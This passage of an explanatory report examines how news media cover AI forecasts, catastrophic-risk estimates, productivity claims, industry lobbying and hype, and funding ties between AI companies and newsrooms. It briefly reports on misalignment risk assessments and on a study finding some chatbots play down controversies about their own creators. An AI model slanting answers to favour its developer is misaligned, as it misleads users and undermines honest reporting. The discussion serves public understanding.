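Recent forecasting errors also support them. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. An AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), had come closer, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panelists who gave the 2047 and 2050 medians answered in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result.

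One argument for later dates is that AI must outperform most people in every occupation, and it could outperform most accountants and programmers for years before it does so in the last one. Mathematics and programming also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the results, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. Lifland and colleagues concede that companies' own estimates of how much AI helps their staff, which some of their extrapolations use, may be too optimistic. And a model that three months ago assigned less than a 4% chance to the present situation may not forecast 2027 reliably.

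Past forecasts don't settle how much to trust predictions about AI. Todd finds that over 18 months almost everyone underestimated AI, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The four failures included a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Both findings can be right, because the ledger picks the most prominent predictions and counts a late success as a miss. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months. A forecaster could therefore predict the direction of progress well but be unreliable on dates.

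Todd's many examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks all depend on the same general improvement in models, so someone who made the single mistake of underestimating that improvement would underestimate all of the scores.

Two opposed quotes would also hide how unsure each expert is. According to Murphy and colleagues, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert who says "2050" may think 2035 quite likely. Reporters should ask for a range and for what would change the expert's mind. The answer is likely to involve the effects of automating AI research. METR (2025) noted that some people expect this automation to transform the economy while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. It surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters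 to find out where they disagreed most.

### How large the catastrophic risk is

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported this and his judgment that current models are low-risk.

A month later METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct.

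Hubinger and METR don't disagree, although a hurried editor could present them as an alarmist and a calm assessor. Hubinger's 10% concerns the coming decade, while METR was reviewing a claim about models that existed in July. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It thought the risk was low mainly because those models were limited in what they could do, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as models improve, which is the best argument for taking high estimates seriously.

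The argument for low estimates is that extinction requires many things to go wrong. An AI system would have to be able to cause it and act in a way that did, and people would have to fail to stop it. Developers may find better methods of training and monitoring, and governments may slow development. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate a probability, so someone who says 10% may find it hard to explain why the figure isn't 1%.

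Waiting a few years will not do much to decide between those figures. Suppose a reader thinks that 10% and 1% per decade are equally likely to be the true risk, and that the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. After three years without a catastrophe, the chance that the higher figure was right falls only from 50% to 49.3%:

0.9^0.3 / (0.9^0.3 + 0.99^0.3) = 0.493

The fact that nothing has happened yet is poor evidence against Hubinger's estimate, and even weaker evidence if most of the risk comes late in the decade. But nobody can check the estimate against a record, so a news story should present it as a judgment.

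### Whether AI has raised productivity

Whether AI has already raised productivity (output per hour of work) is a question about the present, but it is still disputed because AI's effect is hard to isolate.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. But this is mostly the effect of spending on AI, which would raise GDP even if nobody found the data centers useful. Furman called the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large".

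People who believe the gains are real can point to AI companies' revenue. Todd writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Businesses don't usually keep paying for tools that waste their employees' time, but they sometimes buy tools in the hope of later benefits or because their competitors have, so revenue is only indirect evidence.

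Real gains could also be too small to show up in national figures. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI at the end of 2025. If those tasks took a typical amount of time and AI cut each one's time by a fifth, total working time would fall by 0.057 × 0.2, or about 1.1%. Economists would struggle to distinguish a fall of that size, spread over several years, from ordinary changes in productivity. An employee who saves an hour a day and an economist who sees no boom may both be right, so a story that quotes them as opponents should say that only the economist is describing the whole economy.

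### Is there an IPCC for AI?

Two international efforts now summarize research on AI for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries have nominated advisers. The United Nations General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and each year the panel must summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military.

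Like the IPCC, both bodies review existing research and leave policy recommendations to others. But government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for a government to disown them later. The advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* comment on drafts, and the writers decide what goes in. This process is faster and gives governments less control, but it also gives them less of a stake in the result.

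The IPCC defines its terms for uncertainty, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreements in ordinary prose. Its first full edition, from January 2025, says some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, others think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. That summary is honest, but a reporter can't tell from it how many experts hold each view.

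The second edition, from February 2026, reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and could complete some programming tasks that take people hours. It also stressed that they failed at some seemingly simple tasks. By October, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a reporter who still relied on the February report would have badly understated what AI could do in mathematics. The report's account of why experts disagree about risk is less out of date.

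### Nine claims compared

The last column applies to a story that quotes one expert for the claim and one against it, without saying which one most of the evidence supports.

| Claim | Kind of claim | State of the evidence | Effect of quoting one expert on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Capability | Settled by computer-checked proofs, with simpler proofs since | Misleads about the theorem |
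| The refutation gives a faster way to solve the Traveling Salesman problem | Capability | False, since the algorithm offers nothing new for it | Misleads by promoting hype |
| A model scored 94% on FrontierMath | Capability | Settled as a measurement | Misleads about the score, but can inform about what the test measures |
| AI can do a freelancer's job | Capability and forecast | Mixed, since models match professionals on some projects and fail on others | Informs if both discuss the same work |
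| AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | Forecast | Disputed, with some forecasters near even odds and panel medians for a similar milestone about twenty years later | Informs about the dispute, but hides the range and each expert's uncertainty |
| Models in use in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Assessment of the present | METR agrees, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Informs if the experts explain their reasons |
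| The chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade is above 10% | Forecast | Disputed, with no comparable events to count | Informs if the story presents both figures as judgments |
| AI has greatly raised productivity across the US economy | Economic claim about the present | Not visible in national figures, though smaller gains are plausible | Misleads about a large gain, but can inform about a small one |
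| Companies should pause frontier AI development | Value judgment that depends on forecasts | Evidence bears on the risks but can't settle how to weigh them | Informs |

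## Who gains from doubt and from hype about AI

When the evidence about AI is unsettled, people with money at stake may try to influence how the public interprets it. A 2018 paper on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, predicted that companies might do this by promoting doubt, as cigarette and oil companies had.

### A prediction from 2018

The paper called such doubt "politicized skepticism". Industries had mostly used it to protect products that were both risky and profitable. AI could easily become such a product. Some of the world's largest corporations were developing it, and lobbyists could borrow arguments from the many people who were already sincere skeptics.

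Doubt about superintelligence also seemed likely to last. Climate forecasts rest partly on physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, but nobody has an equally simple theory of intelligence, and testing a superintelligent system might itself cause a catastrophe. The people who know the technology best also build it, as if tobacco agronomists were the main experts on whether tobacco causes cancer. Many computer scientists had their own reason to play down grand claims, because earlier overpromising had led to funding cuts, such as those after Britain's Lighthill report in 1973. Their skepticism could be especially persuasive because no company was paying for it.

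There was little politicized skepticism in 2018. Skeptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued politely in journals. Of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many subjects), only two dismissed concerns about its risks. The way some academics defended their field hinted at politics, as did reassurances from executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, but no documents established anyone's motives. The skeptics might also have been right, as the paper acknowledged.

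The financial part of the prediction has held up well. AI became very profitable for some companies, and its developers and investors now spend heavily to influence regulation. The paper was less accurate about what companies would say. It suggested that they might deny that superintelligence was possible, but most leading developers now advertise how powerful their systems are. It also mentioned that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their good deeds. Critics now accuse AI companies of doing this.

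The prediction also concerned companies such as Google and Facebook, which can shape public opinion directly because people get their information through them. Chatbots have since given AI companies another way to do so. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than controversies about other companies. A company might have trained its model to do this, or the bias might have come from the training material, so the result doesn't establish intent. AISST, a student group concerned with AI safety, funded the research.

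### Why hype and doubt can pay together

A company raising money gains if investors think its technology is powerful. When lawmakers consider restricting that technology, the company gains if they think harm is unlikely. It can encourage both beliefs without contradicting itself, because a system can be both powerful and safe.

Hype can even make doubt about harm more valuable, as an invented example shows. Let *a* be the probability people give to AI being very capable, and *h* the probability they give to a very capable AI doing serious harm. The market is worth 100 to the company if AI is very capable. Lawmakers pass strict rules with probability *a* × *h*, and the rules cost the company 60. Its expected gain is

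100*a* − 60*ah* = *a*(100 − 60*h*)

| What the company persuades people of | *a* | *h* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Harm is less likely | 0.4 | 0.25 | 34 |
| AI is more capable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 56 |
| AI is more capable and harm is less likely | 0.8 | 0.25 | 68 |
| AI is more capable and more dangerous | 0.8 | 0.7 | 46.4 |

Doubt about harm is worth 6 to the company at first, but 12 once people believe AI is very capable, because they then have more to worry about.

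Talk of danger can also benefit the company. In the example, it raises the company's gain from 28 to 46.4 if it convinces people that the technology is powerful, but lowers the gain from 56 to 46.4 if they already believe this. Warnings should therefore have been better advertising in 2019, when few people had used a capable language model, than in 2026. The example assumes that rules hurt the company, but a company may want rules that hurt its rivals more.

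Anthropic's share offering in the fall of 2026 combined several of these incentives. According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company boasted before the offering of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", the revenue available if every potential customer bought. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also told investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public.

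The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's IPO filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

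Securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and disclosure protects companies from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. It is more informative that the passage on existential risk is short, because if Anthropic talked about danger mainly to attract investors, it would have had reason to do so at length in this document.

### Research money up to 2020

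Companies can also influence the experts whom reporters call. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the published résumés of computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They counted how many had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. Many résumés didn't give enough information, so the last column below shows how low or high the true share could be:

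| Professors | Number | Funding history known | Funded by a large technology company | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 (52% of those known) | 29–73% |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 (58%) | 36–74% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 (58%) | 39–71% |

Readers may be more familiar with a higher figure from the same study, that 97% of the AI ethics professors had financial ties to these companies. That is 32 of the 33 with a known history, and the ties include past internships and graduate fellowships as well as grants. The companies had funded the same share of ethics professors as of AI professors in general, so the figures give no sign that the companies singled out potential critics.

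Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift toward questions that sponsors like, even if nobody intends it. They do not accuse the companies of trying to manipulate research. They also didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors to test their argument. Their most direct evidence of interference is leaked documents showing that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their papers.

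Google has made the same argument about a critic's funding. It questioned research by the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability because Google's competitor Oracle had funded the group.

These figures are out of date, because the ethics papers in the study date from January 2015 to April 2020, before Anthropic existed and before ChatGPT made AI companies far richer.

### Signs of influence in 100 news articles

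Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for more recent influence in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can turn regulation or public debate to their advantage. These include hiding or minimizing harms and "hyping technologies", which they define as promoting AI's capabilities without evidence or conceptual rigor. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms on their list in 100 articles.

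That total combines two very different samples. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and all of these concerned influence on regulation or debate. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%. The choice of articles made such a large difference that readers can't infer from the total how common these practices are.

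The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labeled each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Another team might well arrive at a different number.

Some labels also assume the company is in the wrong. "Playing victim" covers public complaints that rules are unfair, but some rules are unfair. The most common justification for industry's position, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, which is sometimes true.

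News is an odd source for measuring influence, because the most successful private lobbying never reaches a reporter. Birhane and colleagues say they are describing patterns and can't measure how far companies have captured regulators or whether the mechanisms changed any rules. They also have their own cause, since they want policymakers to treat industry influence as an emergency, and foundations including MacArthur and Luminate support the lab behind the study.

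### Election spending

Political spending is easier to trace because US campaign groups must file reports. Sledge (2026) tracked it for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), two networks of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and who lost his race for Congress.

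AI companies and their investors funded political networks on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The larger network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs with such backers want to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who propose them. The other network, Public First, supports regulation, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the network's advocacy group.

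It is unclear what the spending achieved. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported then lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the group was a rival, and candidates lose for many reasons.

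Election spending is good evidence that some investors want to avoid state rules. It is poor evidence of manufactured doubt, because a super PAC can defeat a bill's author without mentioning AI, whereas a cigarette company had to persuade people that the science was unsettled.

### Whether warnings are marketing

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. On this view, cigarette makers asked for more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives talk about the end of civilization so that politicians will neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making.

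The evidence for this is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new language models, but no company paused. That September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised voluntary rules for AI companies in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril suggests that this didn't require a secret plan, and that executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

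The sequence also fits a simpler explanation, which is that von der Leyen may have taken the warning seriously and later worried more about Europe's competitiveness. Other critics think the warnings had the opposite effect. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* blames them for stringent bills around the world. If critics disagree about whether talk of extinction prevents regulation or causes it, its usefulness to companies can't have been obvious in advance.

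In *Tech Futures* (2026), Kherroubi Garcia compares AI companies' warnings about their own products to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl used in the 1970s for IBM's sales tactics. IBM's salespeople made customers nervous about buying Amdahl's machines. Kherroubi Garcia thinks AI companies now make people nervous about the companies' own products, to show that only the companies can be trusted with them. The examples include OpenAI's refusal to release its GPT-2 model in February 2019 and Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available.

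IBM's tactic cost a competitor sales, while a developer that withholds a model loses its own sales, which weakens the comparison. The developer may still gain attention, which was probably worth more to OpenAI in 2019, when it had little to sell. Outsiders can also check some of these warnings, for example by testing whether a model can break into computers as its developer says.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (seeking rules that serve its own interests). He has worked on AI's risks since 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented his concern about them to sell its products.

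Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but still distrusts his proposals, which would make Anthropic's rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". This criticism is more convincing than the charge that warnings are only marketing, because it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. However, the proposed rules could help Anthropic and still be good rules.

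### A delay of six weeks, or of three days

A company can show that it believes its own warnings by giving something up. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

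The delay may do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecasts that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this forecast slightly underestimates the effect.

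Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones, a measure that sounds smaller but could do more. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the group's model predicts that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Waiting helps more because it slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

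Lifland wants a pause in AI research, which gives him a reason to find Anthropic's delay inadequate. But he welcomes the 14-day wait and several of Amodei's proposals for new laws, so he doesn't seem determined to dismiss whatever Anthropic does.

Two to three days is an estimate of the benefit to safety. The cost to Anthropic could be much larger, since launching a model six weeks late may lose it customers even if research never stopped. The cost could also be close to zero. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

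The delay is much stronger evidence of sincerity if it is expensive. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere company would delay 60% of the time. If the delay is expensive, an insincere company might do it only 10% of the time, and the reader should become 86% confident that Anthropic is sincere (0.6/0.7). If it is cheap, an insincere company might do it 40% of the time, and the reader should be only 60% confident (0.6/1.0). Outsiders don't know whether the delay is expensive or cheap.

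A company may also recover some of the cost of responsible practices, because they can help it attract scarce researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wants this to push competitors into adopting the same practices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission.

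Independent inspectors could help settle such questions. Anthropic has promised evaluators from groups such as METR the same kind of access as employees. Karpf doubts they would stay independent while working beside much better-paid staff whose jobs they could apply for. METR did publicly criticize Anthropic's risk report, so access hasn't silenced it. A law guaranteeing access would make such criticism safer.

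### Donors and critics

People who warn about AI also need money. In its article, Freethink complains that reporters rarely mention who funds groups concerned with AI risk. It names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, received cryptocurrency worth more than $500 million in 2021. That is about ten times what the two super PAC networks spent in the 2026 primaries, although a foundation can spread a gift over many years.

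All three donors also invested in Anthropic in its early years. If they had cared only about that investment, they would have had little reason to fund groups that want AI development to slow down, unless they expected the resulting rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors more. They probably gave more out of conviction than for financial gain.

Strong beliefs can distort judgment, just as money can. Oreskes and Conway argue that hostility to regulation motivated the physicists who disputed climate science more than pay did. A researcher whose salary depends on donors who fear AI would also find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small.

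The critics of these groups also have interests. The Freethink article is partly an extract from its author's forthcoming book about the debate. Kayser-Bril's article appeared in AlgorithmWatch's newsletter, and Kherroubi Garcia runs a company called Kairoi. Those who fear AI most also sell books, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The sums are tiny compared with Anthropic's, but publishing rewards strong claims from either side more than mixed conclusions.

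Freethink suggests that reporters ask who is giving a warning and who pays for their work. Reporters should ask the same about anyone who says there is nothing to worry about.

### Money reaching newsrooms

Some news organizations that report on AI companies also do business with them. OpenAI agreed to license articles from the Associated Press in July 2023 and from Axel Springer, which owns *Politico*, that December. Its 2024 deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns.

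Other publishers have sued AI companies, including *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI. In 2025 it licensed articles to Amazon. A publisher that sues has an interest in both hype and doubt. It can claim larger damages if chatbots are good enough to replace its journalism, but it can also complain that they make things up and attribute them to its reporters.

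These ties affect coverage of AI money itself. The Intercept, which tracked the super PACs, sued OpenAI in 2024. Axios, which reported on Anthropic's delay, accepted funding from OpenAI in 2025 to expand its local news coverage.

Grants and fellowships for journalism come from technology companies and from donors who worry about AI. Abdalla and Abdalla mention $300 million in journalism grants that Facebook announced while facing criticism over disinformation. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft offered up to $10 million in cash and software credits for AI projects and fellowships at local newspapers. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI at established newsrooms, has received money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz funds.

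A grant or a lawsuit gives a newsroom a conflict of interest, but doesn't show that its coverage changed. Reporters may know little about their employer's contracts. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how an outlet's AI stories changed after a deal with how they changed over the same months at outlets that had no deal.

Frightening stories can also attract more readers, which gives newsrooms a reason unrelated to funders to print them. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* said in 2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases.

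### The four-part test applied to AI

The tobacco and oil cases suggested four signs that doubt is manufactured. AI companies' efforts to play down harms or resist rules show some of them:

| Sign | Evidence about AI companies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge contrary to public claims | Google's instructions about tone show that it managed its research, but not what it privately believed about AI's harms | Unknown |
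| Funding of the doubt | Companies have funded academics, and investors fund campaigns against state rules, but these records don't tie the money to doubt about a particular finding | Unmet so far |
| Concealment of that funding | Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Eric Schmidt, then at Google, cited a paper to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it | Met for some political and academic money, but not shown for doubt about AI |
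| Benefit from delay | Companies can sell their products without new restrictions while lawmakers wait | Met, except for companies that would gain from the rules |

The case that doubt about AI is manufactured is therefore much weaker than the case against the cigarette companies. The easiest sign of manufactured doubt to find is that an industry benefits from delay, and nearly every regulated industry does.

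The charge that companies manufacture alarm is hard to prove for the same reason. Proof would require private evidence that executives think the danger is small. Evan Hubinger's high estimate of the risk of extinction suggests that at least some of Anthropic's senior staff think otherwise, though his public estimate can't prove what he privately believes.

Lawsuits eventually made the tobacco companies' internal documents public. The publishers' suits against AI companies may do the same, but mostly for documents about where the training data came from. Suits by people who say an AI system injured them would be more likely to reveal what its developer knew about the danger.

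## How AI stories choose and label their sources

News stories about AI often quote companies that have money at stake in it. In a 2018 study at Oxford's Reuters Institute, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. People from industry made up 33% of the different sources, almost twice the share from universities. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarizes this study and several like it. In Canada, researchers from the Shaping AI project found that established news organizations treated AI more as business news than as science, and quoted "very few critical voices". Saba Rebecca Brause and others reviewed 30 studies and found mostly positive coverage that focused on economics.

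By contrast, computer scientists in industry have complained to Nielsen that the press is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Such stories exist, but people who build AI probably remember them better than routine reports on new products.

A company is a sensible source for what it has just released, so the share of industry sources in stories doesn't measure their accuracy. The danger is that nobody else in the story has tested the product, and few reporters have time to find someone who has. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim of Tarbell that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. Tarbell pays for reporters to cover AI, so it has a reason to see a shortage. But even if the true number was several times higher, most AI stories must have come from people who also covered other subjects.

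### Newer studies find more caution

Most of that research predates the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports fascination with ChatGPT in the coverage, but also much attention to conflicts between governments, companies, experts and citizens. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability".

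Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, and that the papers should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. How much space they should get is partly a value judgment. But a reporter who uses the word "unavoidable" as background presents a forecast as a fact.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies from Utrecht University, also found a cautious tone and more coverage of everyday uses and current effects than of speculative futures. Stories were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. This fits the worry about industry sources, but it doesn't prove that the lack of outside sources caused the difference. Reporters may rely on a vendor alone mainly for minor product news, which would be positive anyway.

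Reliance on one source matters more when the source is making a forecast. Where's Your Ed At's *Sincerity Wins The War* complains that *Business Insider*, *Fortune*, Mashable and others repeated as fact Dario Amodei's estimate that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Reporters couldn't have checked that number, but they could have asked how Amodei arrived at it.

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 48,201 articles from 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 9, 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 8,924 articles in which AI was one of three central topics. For comparison, Piper and Pearman drew 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then labeled each article's tone as negative, neutral or positive.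 The two models also wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced each moral to keywords such as "risk" or "innovation".

North American stories about AI were more negative than those elsewhere, but less negative than other North American stories:

| Region | AI stories with a negative tone | Other stories with a negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

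North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points, so about two thirds of it was associated with the generally gloomier tone of the region's news. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper.

To see how such an adjustment works, suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of negative stories and 30% of all others have a cautionary moral. If half the stories in the first country are negative, 45% of its stories will be cautionary (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30). If only a tenth are negative in the second country, 33% will be. The 12-point gap disappears once researchers compare the countries' negative stories and other stories separately.

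Adjusting for a region's usual tone can also remove too much. A story about a chatbot that gave someone dangerous advice is negative because of what happened, and its warning may be entirely justified. Treating the tone as a regional habit would dismiss that warning even if the facts support it.

There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough. According to the appendix, Piper and Pearman asked the models how each story represented AI, a question ill-suited to comparison stories that barely mention it, so the 40.8% may poorly measure how gloomy North American news is in general. Their list of cautionary keywords includes "trust" and "security", so a story praising a secure product could count as a warning. Human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant (96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's), but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly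 to moderately.

The other regions aren't a neutral standard either. One of the two Chinese sources is *China Daily*, a state newspaper. Piper and Pearman conclude that North American negativity skews stories toward caution, but North American coverage could also look more negative by comparison if reporters elsewhere had less freedom to criticize.

### Tone and accuracy

Even a perfect measure of tone would not reveal whether the press describes AI correctly. These four invented headlines could all have appeared in November 2026:

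| Tone | Accurate | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "AI refutes 1999 hypothesis about hard problems" | "AI breakthrough finds fastest delivery routes" |
| Negative | "Best AI model falls short on most freelance projects" | "AI still can't prove anything new" |

A newspaper that ran both accurate headlines would get the same tone score as one that ran both misleading ones. Warnings make the problem worse. A story that says AI may soon overpower humanity has a negative tone, but it could still be hype because it makes a very strong claim about what AI will be able to do.

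Boykoff and Boykoff could test the accuracy of climate stories by comparing them with IPCC reports. Earlier studies of AI news mostly mapped themes or sentiment instead, as Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They gathered 31,252 articles from six countries and sorted the harms in them by type. Right-leaning US outlets gave most attention to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones to its social, economic and environmental effects. These results show which dangers readers are likely to hear about, but not how well the outlets reported them.

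A study of AI coverage modeled on the climate one would need a standard that changes with the date. Researchers could take one ability at a time, such as solving open mathematical problems, and code whether each story matched, overstated or understated the best test results on the day it appeared. "AI can't solve famous open problems" was a fair description in 2024 but false by October 2026, so applying the same standard to every story would wrongly count earlier ones as inaccurate. For forecasts, researchers would need surveys of expert opinion from around the time of each story, and would have to accept a wide range of views as reasonable.

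The existing samples are also old. Brennen's study dates from 2018, Magalhães and Smit's sample ends in September 2023, Piper and Pearman's in September 2024, and Allaham and colleagues' in October 2024. None includes coverage of the jump in AI coding ability in late 2025 or the mathematical results of 2026. Piper and Pearman suspect that the morals of AI stories may change slowly because a region's news habits do. That may be true of tone, but stories written in the same tone can become less accurate if the technology improves and reporters don't update their assumptions.

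### Skeptics and boosters

Reporters simplify disputes about AI partly through the labels they use. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* notes that US journalists typically write just "AI", whatever kind of system they mean. A reader may then apply a doubt about chatbots to software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Reporters also sort the people in these disputes into skeptics and boosters.

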